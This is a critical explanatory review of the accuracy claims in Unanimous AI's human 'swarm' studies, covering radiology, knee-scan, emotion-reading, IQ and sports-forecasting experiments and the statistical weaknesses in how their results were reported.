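# How accurate are Unanimous AI's human swarms? The published studies and the doubts about them

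## What a swarm does and what it should be compared with

Unanimous AI is a Californian company, founded by Louis Rosenberg, that sells software for group decisions and forecasts. Its programs link people over the internet into what the company calls a swarm, a group that settles on one answer together in real time instead of sending in separate votes. The idea comes from honeybees, which choose a new nest site through a contest among members of the colony that ends when support for one site passes a threshold. The company holds that people linked in a similar way judge and forecast better than they do alone. The *Publications* list on its website includes titles announcing victories over professional sports handicappers, Las Vegas bookmakers and the online prediction market Polymarket. How much these victories mean depends on what the swarm is compared with, and choosing a suitable comparison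 requires knowing how the software arrives at an answer.

### A Swarm AI session

The company's older method, Swarm AI, is graphical. *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest account of it, describing a trial in which eight radiologists judged chest X-rays for pneumonia. Each sat at a separate computer, saw the same X-ray at the same time and first answered alone. The researchers kept these answers for comparison. Then the group turned to a shared screen with a puck in the middle and the possible answers around it. Each participant steered a small magnet with a mouse, touchpad or touchscreen.

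Each participant's magnet pulls the puck towards an answer, and it pulls harder the closer it is to the puck's rim. Because the puck keeps moving, anyone who stops adjusting their magnet loses influence. Participants therefore give input continuously, rather than voting once as in a poll. A participant whose favourite answer is losing can keep pulling for it or switch to the next-best option, and everyone else can react.

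The software adjusts the weight of each participant's pull from moment to moment, based on how strongly it infers they hold their view. It infers this from how their magnet moves relative to the others. Rosenberg and colleagues describe participants as ranging from "entrenched" through "flexible" to "fickle", but they do not give the formula for the weights.

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 13 radiologists used the same platform in two groups. They could not talk and did not know who the others were, so they could influence one another only by pulling on the puck. No group needed more than 60 seconds to bring the puck to an answer.

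The five possible answers in the 2019 study were ranges of probability: 0–5%, 5–25%, 25–65%, 65–85% and 85–100%. The researchers calculated a single figure using a method they call swarm interpolation. They squared the total pull towards each range, then divided each square by the sum of all five to get that range's weight. Finally, they multiplied each weight by the midpoint of its range and added up the results.

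Suppose the radiologists pull with a total force of 3 towards 5–25% and 2 towards 0–5%. The squares are 9 and 4, so the weights are 9/13 and 4/13. The midpoints are 15% and 2.5%, and the weighted average is about 11%. One real case in the study split between these two ranges and came out at 11.1%. Without squaring, the result in the example would be 10%, so squaring moves it towards the stronger side. A swarm's score therefore reflects both the group's behaviour and the rules the researchers apply to it.

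### Hyperchat AI

A puck can only move to answers that someone has put on the screen. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) concede in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* that the earlier swarms could handle only narrow tasks such as multiple choice and probability forecasts. The company's newer method, Hyperchat AI, replaces the puck with conversation. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) describe a platform called Thinkscape in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*. It splits a large group into chat rooms of four to seven people. In each room, an AI agent built on a large language model summarises the discussion, and another agent presents the points in a neighbouring room as if it were a member there, so that a good argument can spread through the whole group. The 2023 study needed no final vote, because a language model read the chat every few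 messages and scored each person's support for each option from −3 to +3, counting silence as 0. The option with the highest average won. For the latest version, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, tested agents that search the web during the discussion and add facts unprompted. These agents give the group information its members lacked at the start, so comparing it with unaided individuals would reveal little about the value of the discussion itself.

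### Five possible comparisons

A common way to score a forecast of whether an event will happen is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average of these squared gaps over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better. If three people put the chance of an event at 60%, 70% and 20%, and it happens, they score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.64.

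The *average individual* is the mean of those three scores, 0.297. The *crowd average* is the score of a single forecast, the average of the three answers. That forecast is 50%, and it scores 0.25. Averaging the answers therefore reduces the error by 16%, without anyone talking to each other or learning anything.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) states the rule behind this result, the diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of the average answer equals the mean squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers. In the example, the individuals' mean squared error is 0.297 and the variance is 0.047, so the squared error of the average answer is 0.25. Since a variance is never negative, the crowd average can never do worse than the average individual on this measure, and it does better whenever people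 disagree. A swarm that beats the average individual may therefore have done no more than average its members' views indirectly.

It may even have done harm. If the three forecasters talk and settle on 48%, their joint forecast scores 0.270, worse than the 0.25 they would have got from plain averaging. A paper on this group could still truthfully report that discussion cut the error by 9% compared with individuals. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) show that this pattern is common. They reanalysed 2,236 group trials from six earlier experiments and found that answers moved closer together in 90% of them. The rule above guarantees that whenever this happens, the individuals' error improves more than the group's, or worsens less. Individuals usually became more accurate after contact with others, often even when their group's average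 answer got worse.

Some swarm papers also report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between forecast and outcome without the squaring. On a yes-or-no question, averaging forecasts doesn't improve this score. The three forecasts miss by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, which makes 0.5 on average, and their average forecast of 50% also misses by 0.5. Absolute error also rewards exaggeration. If an event truly has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% will miss by 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 100% will miss by only 0.30. A swarm that pushes its answers towards the extremes can therefore look better on this measure without being better informed.

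*Majority vote* is the answer that most people chose when alone. Two of the three forecasters thought the event more likely than not, so the vote is yes, which is correct. Beating a vote is a fairer test than beating the average individual. But a vote, unlike the crowd average, ignores how sure people were, so a swarm that collects degrees of confidence starts with an advantage.

The *best individual* in the example has the best score, 0.09, but nobody could have known beforehand that the person who said 70% would do best. Picking the top scorer after the results are in partly selects for luck, so a swarm that scores worse than that person has not necessarily done badly. An expert chosen in advance for a good record is a more useful comparison, because a buyer could have hired that expert instead of using the swarm.

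*Market odds* are the hardest of the five to beat, since they already pool the views of many people with money at stake. A swarm that reliably beat them would be valuable, but the result wouldn't show that swarming was the cause, because the average of the same people's separate answers might have beaten the market too.

The crowd average is therefore the comparison that tests the company's central idea, because only a gain over it is evidence that the interaction helped. Even such a gain has two other possible explanations. One is that the swarm weights people's input by their inferred conviction, which a survey could do without any interaction by asking people how sure they are and weighting their answers accordingly. The other is practice. In both X-ray studies, the radiologists answered alone first and then saw the same image again as a swarm, so the swarm had the benefit of a second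 look. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) makes the same criticism of older research on group judgement, where discussion groups could reconsider their answers and people working alone could not. A simple remedy is to let the individuals answer twice as well.

### Why interaction might help or hurt

Averaging works because people answering separately make partly independent mistakes, which cancel out. Once they can see each other's answers, they begin to copy, and their mistakes become more alike. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 144 participants in Zurich, in sessions of 12. Each participant answered six factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. They gave five successive estimates for each question and were paid for close ones. Depending on the question, they saw none of the others'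 answers, the group's average after each round, or everyone's full record of estimates.

When people saw the others' answers, their estimates became much more alike, but the error of the group as a whole barely changed. The estimates also shifted so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of the group's range and further from the middle. People grew more confident without the group becoming more accurate. That is awkward for anyone buying a swarm's advice, because a swarm produces quick and confident agreement.

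In the same experiment, many guesses were far too high, and the ordinary mean came closer to the truth than individual first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large guesses, raised that to 77.1%. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, but for prices or quantities, a researcher can make a swarm look good by comparing it with a poorly chosen average.

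The evidence on the other side comes from an experiment published in 2017 by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others in networks of 40 with one highly connected member at the centre. A control group made the same three estimates with no information about anyone else. The group's estimate improved in the equal networks. In the centralised networks it was as likely to get worse as to get better, because the result depended on whether the central person happened to be right.

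The equal networks improved because people with better answers changed them less. People who keep their answers while others move pull the average towards their own position, so if they tend to be right, the average gets closer to the truth. Pilgrim and Becker describe the result as a balance between calibration, where people follow those who are accurate, and herding, where people follow those who are close to the average. The group gets worse when herding is stronger. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that whether social influence helps depends on how the first guesses are spread as well as on the shape of the network. A success on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another.

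Swarm AI infers conviction from how people move their magnets, so its weighting seems to rely on the people who hold firm also being well informed. There is decent evidence that they tend to be when the question asks for a numerical estimate. For questions with two possible answers, such as which team will win, Becker notes that confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right, so giving confident people more weight would make a mistaken majority more firmly mistaken. Many of the company's tests use two-answer questions. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a swarm should be more accurate than the average of its own crowd.

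### What to ask of a study

When a paper's headline result is a swarm's gain over "individuals", it's worth checking the results for the crowd average of the same people on the same questions. If the paper doesn't report one, readers can learn little about the swarm from the gain.

An accuracy score is more reliable when it comes from more independent cases. A method that is right 80% of the time can score anywhere from about 68% to 90% on 50 cases by luck alone. Testing both methods on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, but having more groups judge those cases does not increase their number. In the 2019 study, two swarms read the same 50 X-rays, which gave 100 answers about 50 patients.

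Readers need to know which results the researchers chose in advance. Patel and colleagues scored their swarms on five measures and compared them with two AI models and with the radiologists' separate answers, combined in different ways. Making several comparisons is not improper, but when a method has no real advantage, about one comparison in twenty will still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Similarly, a bettor who tries several staking rules on past games will find one that made money. Lodging a prediction or an analysis plan before the outcome is known removes the doubt about whether a favorable result was picked afterwards.

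Employees of Unanimous AI co-wrote both X-ray papers with doctors from Stanford. Outside partners can supply patients and expertise, and they lend a result some credibility, but an independent replication requires people with no stake in the company to control the design, the data and the analysis.

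## Tests with known answers: X-rays, knee scans and intelligence tests

Swarms are easiest to judge on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The company's best-known tests of this kind use chest X-rays, where the known answer is whether the patient had pneumonia.

### Eight radiologists in 2018

Orenstein recounts in *A Swarm of Insight* that Louis Rosenberg approached Stanford's radiology department and proposed a contest with CheXNet, a Stanford program that reads chest X-rays with a deep neural network. Its developers had announced in 2017 that it detected pneumonia better than radiologists. Eight radiologists read 50 X-rays, first alone and then as a swarm. When Rosenberg and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as a diagnosis of pneumonia, the average individual was right 73% of the time, the swarm 82% and CheXNet 60%.

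The "33%" in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in the error rate, from 27% to 18%. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, from 73% to 82%, but IEEE Spectrum's *AI-Human “Hive Mind” Diagnoses Pneumonia* described the swarm as 33% more accurate than individual doctors, which would put its accuracy at 97%. The other headline figure, "22%" over CheXNet, is the gap in percentage points between the swarm's 82% accuracy and CheXNet's 60%. Ridley (2018), in *C-MIMI*, applies the 22% to the mean absolute error, where the gap was almost the same.

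The swarm also did better than CheXNet on AUC, which does not depend on the 50% cut-off. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The swarm scored 0.906 and CheXNet 0.708. The F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the share of pneumonia cases found, was 0.75 for the swarm, 0.64 for individuals and 0.63 for CheXNet. Neither F1 lead was statistically significant, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that 50 cases were too few to show a difference.

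The paper reports neither a crowd average nor a majority vote for the eight radiologists, so all of the nine-point gain could have come from pooling their opinions, with no help from the interaction.

The individual answers were also less precise than the swarm's. Each radiologist chose one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, while the swarm chose a range and then a value within it. The 40–60% range included the cut-off, and the researchers do not explain how they classified radiologists who chose it. They recommended a finer scale for future work. They also recommended more reliable diagnoses, because the X-rays came from a public collection whose labels might be wrong.

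In case some labels were wrong, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the X-rays on which CheXNet and the swarm agreed. The swarm still had the smaller absolute error. But when two methods give the same correct diagnosis, the one with the probability closer to 0 or 1 always has the smaller error, so this check gives little evidence about which method is better at diagnosis.

### Thirteen radiologists in 2019

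Matthew Lungren, a Stanford radiologist who co-wrote the 2018 paper and was one of its eight participants, told Orenstein that a follow-up would use 100 X-rays and firmer diagnoses. Patel and colleagues used firmer diagnoses but kept to 50 X-rays, to make the sessions practical and avoid tiring the readers. The US National Science Foundation helped fund the work. According to the paper's declaration of interests, the authors from outside Unanimous AI controlled the methods and analysis.

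The X-rays came from the first 50 eligible patients in hospital records from 2015 to 2017, all with symptoms suggesting pneumonia. Patel and colleagues counted a patient as free of pneumonia only if the original radiologist had read the X-ray as clear, a CT scan within a day also showed no pneumonia, and the patient received no antibiotics. They counted a patient as having pneumonia only if the original radiologist had seen it on the X-ray, the patient took antibiotics and got better, and later imaging showed the lungs clearing. This gave 30 negative cases and 20 positive ones.

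These rules make the answers more trustworthy, but they also exclude every patient whose X-ray the original radiologist misread. Using only images that a radiologist read correctly probably overstates radiologists' accuracy relative to software. It gives the swarm no obvious advantage over its members' separate answers.

Thirteen radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities took part, in groups of seven and six. The paper's text contains several slips, so the figures below come from its main results table.

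| Method | Group of 7: correct | AUC | Brier score | Group of 6: correct | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 75% | 0.763 | 0.188 | 78% | 0.814 | 0.166 |
| Majority vote | 78% | – | – | 80% | – | – |
| Crowd average | 80% | 0.838 | 0.145 | 80% | 0.873 | 0.135 |
| Swarm | 84% | 0.840 | 0.139 | 84% | 0.883 | 0.128 |

Plain averaging accounts for most of the swarms' improvement over individuals on the Brier score, where lower is better. In the group of seven, the swarm scored 0.049 better than the average individual, and averaging alone gave 0.043 of that. In the group of six, averaging gave 0.031 of the 0.038 improvement. On AUC, the swarms beat the crowd average by only 0.002 and 0.010.

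The swarms look better when judged by the number of correct diagnoses. Each got 42 of the 50 X-rays right, compared with 40 for the crowd average. The group of seven found one more case of pneumonia and correctly cleared one more patient, while the group of six found two more cases.

It's doubtful that a difference of two X-rays per group is a real advantage. Patel and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of correct diagnoses between the swarm and the crowd average when they tested each group separately. They found one only when they pooled the groups into 100 diagnoses. In that test, the probability of a result at least this good if the swarm had no real advantage was below 5% (p < 0.05). Even in the pooled data, the swarm was not significantly better on AUC or the Brier score.

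Those 100 diagnoses concern only 50 patients, and an image that misleads one group will tend to mislead the other. The result would be fragile even if the diagnoses were independent. The swarms' net gain was four diagnoses. At best, they corrected four of the crowd average's mistakes and made no new ones. If neither method were better, each of those four disagreements would be equally likely to favour either method, and all four would favour the swarms one time in 16. This gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

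The swarms also had the benefit of a second look, and nobody measured how much the radiologists would have improved by simply looking twice.

The swarms beat the crowd average most clearly on mean absolute error, at 0.233 against 0.264 for the two groups combined. But this measure rewards extreme answers, which swarm interpolation tends to produce. A crowd average pushed towards the extremes in the same way might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

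Each session took two hours, so a group of seven spent about 17 minutes of combined specialist time per X-ray, including the solo reading. Safwan Halabi, a Stanford radiologist and co-author of both papers, told Orenstein that the method was too cumbersome for daily practice. He thought it might suit second opinions and legal cases.

### Adding better software

Patel and colleagues also tested CheXMax, a version of CheXNet they had retrained on a larger and better-labelled set of X-rays. CheXNet got 70% of the 50 cases right, with an AUC of 0.685. CheXMax got 82% right, with an AUC of 0.938, significantly above the combined swarms' 0.868. CheXMax was therefore better than the swarms at ranking patients by how likely they were to have pneumonia.

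The swarms had a Brier score of 0.134 against CheXMax's 0.287, where lower is better. Patel and colleagues concluded that the swarms were better at judging the probability of pneumonia in a particular patient. But the gap reflects the scale of CheXMax's outputs more than the swarms' skill at diagnosis. Those outputs ran so low that the researchers counted anything above about 4% as pneumonia, so they were not usable as probabilities. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than CheXMax. Converting the outputs to a sensible scale would improve CheXMax's Brier score without changing how it ranked the X-rays.

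The two methods made different mistakes. CheXMax found 90% of the pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged 23% of the other patients, while the swarms found 70% of the cases and wrongly flagged 7%. Patel and colleagues therefore built a combined system in which CheXMax read every X-ray and the swarms took over whenever its output fell between 2.5% and 5.5%, close to the cut-off. That sent 20 of the 50 X-rays to the swarms, of which CheXMax had classified 13 as negative and seven as positive.

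Both groups judged all 20 X-rays, which gave 40 diagnoses. The swarms agreed with CheXMax on 29 and overruled it on 11, each time changing a weak positive to a negative. Ten of the 11 changes were correct, and accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. However, the 11 changes involved only seven X-rays, so the improvement comes from very few patients.

The result could also have depended on where the researchers drew the band. They checked this by varying the number of X-rays they sent to the swarms, starting with those closest to the cut-off. The combined system was significantly more accurate than CheXMax alone when the swarms received between 6% and 32% of the cases. Accuracy fell back to 84% when they received all of them. A lucky choice of band is therefore a less likely explanation, but the check used the same 50 X-rays, so it can't show how the system would do on new patients. The researchers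 also didn't try using the crowd average for the doubtful cases, which might have corrected the same mistakes with less effort.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was very small and that they chose the patients from past records. Some patients might have had another illness that doctors treated as pneumonia. They did not test swarms that could see the software's answer while deliberating. They also accept that a swarm may be unnecessary for a task as simple as finding pneumonia on an X-ray.

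### Knee scans in San Francisco

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tried Swarm AI on a harder task, deciding which parts of the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, were damaged. In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues (2022) had readers assess MRI scans of 36 knees that a surgeon later examined from the inside with a small camera. The researchers then sorted the answers into no damage, damage in one region, and damage in more than one.

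Three specialists and five radiology residents (trainees) first read the scans alone and rated their confidence. At least 15 days later, each group judged the same scans as a swarm. Three of the residents returned after another 15 days for a smaller swarm. These gaps improve on the X-ray studies because they make readers less likely to remember particular scans, but the swarm still always came after the solo reading.

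Shah and colleagues measured agreement with the surgeon using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They compared the swarms with a majority vote and with the most confident reader's answer.

| Readers | Majority vote | Most confident reader | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 specialists | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 3 residents | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
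| 5 residents | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The swarm did better each time, and by much wider margins than in the X-ray studies. Most of the change came from healthy knees. Individual readers saw damage in almost every knee, and the specialists' majority vote recognised only two of the 15 undamaged ones, while their swarm recognised eight. But the swarm missed two of the 21 damaged knees, all of which the majority vote had caught, so sensitivity (the share of damaged knees identified) fell from 100% to 90.4%. On the simpler question of whether a knee was damaged at all, the specialists' score rose from 23 to 27 correct out of 36.

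A swarm may be able to correct a bias that most of its members share, which a vote cannot do, because doubters can keep pulling for their answer. But the same pattern could appear if the readers had become more reluctant to report damage the second time. A second solo reading would have helped to separate these explanations.

The size of the gain also depended on whose findings counted as correct. When the researchers judged the five residents against the most senior specialist instead of the surgeon, the majority vote scored 0.32 and the swarm 0.39. Shah and colleagues note that surgeons have a narrow field of view and that a knee can change between the scan and the operation. Agreement may have been low throughout because the readers saw only one type of MRI image, without the other views and clinical notes they would normally have. The researchers state that the study was too small to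 show a statistically significant advantage for the swarm over individuals or majority votes.

### Reading emotions

The largest experiment by number of groups involved 302 college students in 61 project teams. They took a standard test in which people look at a photograph of someone's eyes and choose one of four words for the emotion. Two papers by Askay, Metcalf and colleagues, *Enhancing Group Social Perceptiveness through a Swarm-based Decision-Making Platform* and *Amplifying the Social Intelligence of Teams Through Human Swarming*, report this same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both papers have authors from California Polytechnic State University and Unanimous AI.

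The students took the test alone and then, one to three weeks later, took it again as Swarm AI teams. The researchers dropped one mislabelled question and scored the other 35. The average individual got 31.5% wrong, compared with 25.9% for the most popular answer in each team and 15.3% for the swarm.

Much of the swarm's lead over the vote came from how the researchers scored ties. They marked every tie as an error, and votes were tied on 12% of questions. Swarms failed to settle on an answer only 0.6% of the time. When Askay and colleagues gave partial credit for ties that included the right answer, the vote's error rate fell to 19.3% and the swarm's advantage shrank from 10.7 percentage points to four, or about one and a half questions out of 35.

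That smaller gap was still statistically significant, and with 61 teams it is harder to dismiss as luck than the two extra X-rays. But only 266 of the 302 students completed the solo test, so some teams' votes lacked answers from every member, which tends to make a vote less accurate. The researchers also acknowledge that the students may have done better the second time because they remembered the questions. They did not compare the swarms with a survey that asks about confidence.

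### Gumballs and IQ tests

The company's newer method, Hyperchat AI, has had fewer accuracy tests. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The average individual was off by 55%, the crowd average by 25% and the swarm by 12%. This is the right comparison because the same people took part in both conditions, but it covers only one question, so the swarm could have been closer by luck. The researchers tested the swarm's lead for statistical significance only against the average individual.

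The 2024 IQ study by Rosenberg and colleagues used a whole test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the image that completes a pattern. Groups of about 35 paid participants, split into seven linked chat rooms of five, discussed each question for up to four minutes. Another 35 people took the test alone. The swarm members had not already answered the questions, so they did not get a second try at them.

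The individuals averaged 45.7% and the swarms 80.5%. To convert these scores to IQ, the researchers set the individuals' average at 100 and counted each standard deviation above it as 15 points. The standard deviation was 18.6 percentage points, so the swarms were 1.87 standard deviations ahead and scored 128. That figure is relative to 35 paid volunteers, not to the general population. Rosenberg and colleagues report that groups gained 14 IQ points in an earlier test with the puck and magnets.

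The researchers also estimated what pooling would achieve without any discussion. They drew individual tests at random, sorted them into six small groups, took the most popular answer in each group and then the most popular answer across the groups. Repeating this 10,000 times gave an average of 64.1%, or an IQ of 115. The simulated vote therefore produced more than half of the 28-point IQ gain over individuals. That share might be higher with a single vote of all 35 people, because voting in two stages discards the size of each group's majority, but the paper does not report such a vote.

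The remaining 13 points are still better evidence that interaction helps than anything in the X-ray studies. On the harder half of the questions, individuals averaged 29.5% and the swarms 70.1%. Discussion can help here because someone who spots the pattern can explain it, and the others can check the explanation against the picture. But that would also happen in an ordinary chat room, and the study had no group that talked without the AI agents, so it can't show that Hyperchat AI's particular design was responsible. The advantage also might not carry over to forecasting, where nobody can check an argument against the answer until the event has happened.

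## Forecasts of sport and financial markets

Unanimous AI has run most of its forecasting tests on sport, where bookmakers' odds provide a demanding benchmark.

The first tests were small. In one, 75 American football fans predicted ten college bowl games "against the spread", which means betting on whether a team will beat a points margin set by bookmakers. If bookmakers favour a team by 5.5 points, a bet on it pays only if it wins by six or more. According to the research blog Data Colada, bookmakers aim for a margin that gives each side a 50% chance, which makes it very hard to do better than a coin toss. *Amplifying Prediction Accuracy using Swarm A.I* (Rosenberg and Pescetelli, 2017) reports that the fans got an average of 50% of the games right alone and 70% as a swarm. Coin tosses would do at least as well as the swarm, with seven or more of the ten games right, 17% of the time.

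Rosenberg and Pescetelli's study covered 50 English Premier League matches over five weeks, with groups of 25 to 31 people, nearly all American. The average individual got 55% right and the swarm got 72%. SAM, a computer model whose predictions the BBC published, got 64%. The researchers call the swarm's gain "131% amplification", though 72 is only 31% more than 55. The swarm's lead over the average individual was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The researchers had everyone's separate predictions but did not report how accurate a majority vote would have been.

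Madan's *Why bees could be the secret to superhuman intelligence*, a repost of a BBC article, describes a test that journalists requested. A swarm of 21 people predicted ten Premier League matches and got six right, and a £1 bet on each made a total profit of 62p. The article also mentions a swarm of 29 that beat a separate crowd of 469 by 68% to 48% on 20 bets about one Super Bowl. Bets on a single game often win or lose together, so those 20 bets are much weaker evidence than bets on 20 separate games.

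### The 85% hockey result

For *Artificial Swarm Intelligence vs Vegas Betting Markets*, Rosenberg and Willcox (2018) asked groups of 25 to 36 fans to predict ten National Hockey League games a week for 20 weeks. Over all 200 games, the swarm was right 61% of the time, against 55% expected from the odds. That lead of about 12 games just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0665). The abstract gives a success rate of 85% for the swarm, against 62% expected from the odds "across the 200 games", but both figures describe only 20 games.

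The other 20 games are the "picks of the week". After predicting each week's games, the swarm chose the forecast it considered most likely to be right, and 17 of the 20 were correct. The groups made their picks before the games, which counts in the study's favour. For a bettor, knowing which forecasts to trust is more useful than being able to predict every game.

The evidence for that skill is weaker than the paper suggests. If each pick had a 62% chance of being right, the probability of getting at least 17 out of 20 right would be about 0.024. Rosenberg and Willcox report 0.0057 and do not name their test. They may have calculated the chance of beating the swarm's score instead of matching or beating it, since the probability of at least 18 correct picks is about 0.006. The corrected figure is still below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but it is based on only 20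 games.

Every participant also predicted the games alone in a survey, but Rosenberg and Willcox don't report the results. A majority vote of the survey answers might have matched the swarm's 61%, and the game with the most agreement in the survey might have been as good a pick of the week.

The paper's 170% return comes from a simulation that started with $100 and bet 15% of the pot on each week's pick. A loss shrank the pot by 15%, while a typical win, at the odds on these games, increased it by about 9%. Seventeen wins and three losses turn $100 into about $270 (100 × 1.091¹⁷ × 0.85³). Because the gains compound, a few results make a large difference, and with 13 wins and seven losses the pot would have ended roughly where it began. Betting the same amount each week would have made a profit of about 37% of the money staked.

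Rosenberg and Willcox contrast the 170% gain with a 41% loss from betting on the bookmakers' favourite each week. A bookmaker's cut of 5% would cost that strategy about 14% of the pot on average, so the favourites also had an unlucky run. Spreading the weekly 15% over all ten of the swarm's forecasts returned 22%.

### Choosing which games to bet on

The company's next basketball study, *Dense Neural Network used to Amplify the Forecasting Accuracy* by Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues, used software to look for the swarms' best forecasts. Groups of 28 to 43 fans predicted National Basketball Association (NBA) games over 25 weeks of the 2017–18 season. The swarms picked the winner 71.8% of the time, against 66.5% expected from the odds (p = 0.03). Betting 15% of the pot each week, spread over every forecast, returned 25%.

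When the researchers resampled the games to see how much luck could have affected the 25% return, the 90% range ran from a 7% loss to a 62% gain. They write that they are not confident the strategy would make money (p = 0.112). The company's press release, *AI System Beats Vegas at NBA Forecasting* (PR Newswire, 2019), nevertheless called the return "statistically significant".

To select bets, Willcox and colleagues trained a neural network to score each forecast from the participants' behaviour, such as how many pulled for each answer at different moments and how long the swarm took to settle. A second program combined that score with the odds to estimate the return on each bet. They trained both programs on swarms about ice hockey and American football, which kept the training data separate from the basketball games.

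They then tried three cut-offs. The strictest, which produced 92 bets, gave the 57% return reported in the abstract. This was not significantly better than betting on everything (p = 0.23). It was also no safer, since both strategies made a profit in 89% of the resampled seasons.

The result also depended heavily on the training data. In an earlier version of the paper, Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) trained the network on 1,065 forecasts, some of them for baseball, and tested it on 213 basketball games. Betting whenever the software expected a profit returned 48%. For the final version they used 424 training forecasts, none for baseball, and 238 test games, and the same betting rule returned 29.5%. They made these changes after the season had ended and did not explain them.

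In the company's largest sports study, *“Human Swarms” of Novice Sports Fans Beat Professional Handicappers*, Schumann, Rosenberg and Willcox (2023) had groups of about 24 fans predict all 1,027 games in four National Football League seasons against the spread. They selected 368 games to bet on, about five a week, and won 62.5% of those bets. At typical odds, a bettor needs to win about 52.4% to break even. The researchers said professionals usually win 55%, but no professionals took part in the study.

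The researchers chose the bets using four rules, some of which went against the swarm's own answer, so the 62.5% does not measure how often the swarm was right. One rule was to bet against the pick with the strongest support, on the theory that the public was overconfident about that team. Another was to back an underdog the swarm had chosen, but only if its support was below 67.5%. The paper does not give the accuracy of the swarm or the individuals over all 1,027 games.

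Schumann and colleagues do not say when they settled on these rules or how they arrived at 67.5%. They also do not mention developing the rules on separate games before testing them. If they developed the rules on the same four seasons they used for testing, the accuracy figure is almost certainly too high.

Trying many rules and keeping the best could produce even this result by luck, although the chance of winning 230 of 368 coin tosses is only about one in a million. Suppose each of the four rules selected 92 games and won 62.5% of its bets. Each rule's record would then have roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of arising by luck, so somebody who tried enough thresholds and groupings could find such rules. Together, the four records would look like the one-in-a-million result. The researchers tightened their significance threshold to allow for the ten tests they reported, but that does not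 correct for rules they may have tried and dropped. A fifth season under the same rules would be a much better test.

### Forecasting by conversation

In the Hyperchat AI studies, fans discussed the games in small chat rooms linked by AI agents. *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of 59 baseball games by groups of about 24 people. The headline result is that 21 of the 27 "high confidence" forecasts were right (78%), against 57% expected from the odds (p = 0.020). On the other 32 games, the groups were right 41% of the time, against an expected 53%.

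Overall, the groups got 34 of 59 forecasts right, or 58%, when the odds implied about 55%. That is a lead of fewer than two games, and luck alone would produce one that large more than a third of the time. The groups may still have known which forecasts to trust, as in the hockey study. But if they were more confident about games where they knew more than the bookmakers, it's odd that they did worse than the odds on the rest. When the researchers narrowed the high-confidence forecasts to those with above-average rates of conversation, accuracy rose to 88%.

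Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) again used conversation as a filter in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*. Groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted 56 NBA games against the spread, and the researchers set aside six as toss-ups because the group's average answer was too close to the middle. Of the other 50 forecasts, 31 (62%) were right. The p-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the swarm's favour.

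Rosenberg and colleagues then removed the 12 games on which participants had typed the least per minute. Only five of those 12 forecasts were right, so accuracy on the remaining 38 rose to 68% and the p-value fell to 0.017. However, when most of the forecasts are already right, removing some games can easily make the result statistically significant. Removing 12 of the 50 games at random would have produced a significant result at the 5% level about one time in four. The chance of finding a filter that produces one is higher still when there are several filters and cut-offs to choose from.

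The researchers had a reason to look at conversation, because the earlier baseball study had suggested that livelier discussions produce better forecasts. But they had divided the baseball forecasts at the average rate of conversation, and this time they separated the quietest quarter of games from the rest. The difference between the two groups of basketball games is also too small to be convincing. If conversation made no difference, the 12 quietest games would still contain five or fewer correct forecasts about 9% of the time.

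Rosenberg and colleagues compare the swarm's 68% accuracy on the 38 filtered games with the 54.8% accuracy of Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events, on what they describe as the full 50 games (p = 0.062). Polymarket could not have scored exactly 54.8% on 50 games, since 27 correct forecasts would be 54% and 28 would be 56%. If the figure is roughly right, comparing it with the swarm's 62% on all 50 games gives a p-value of about 0.19.

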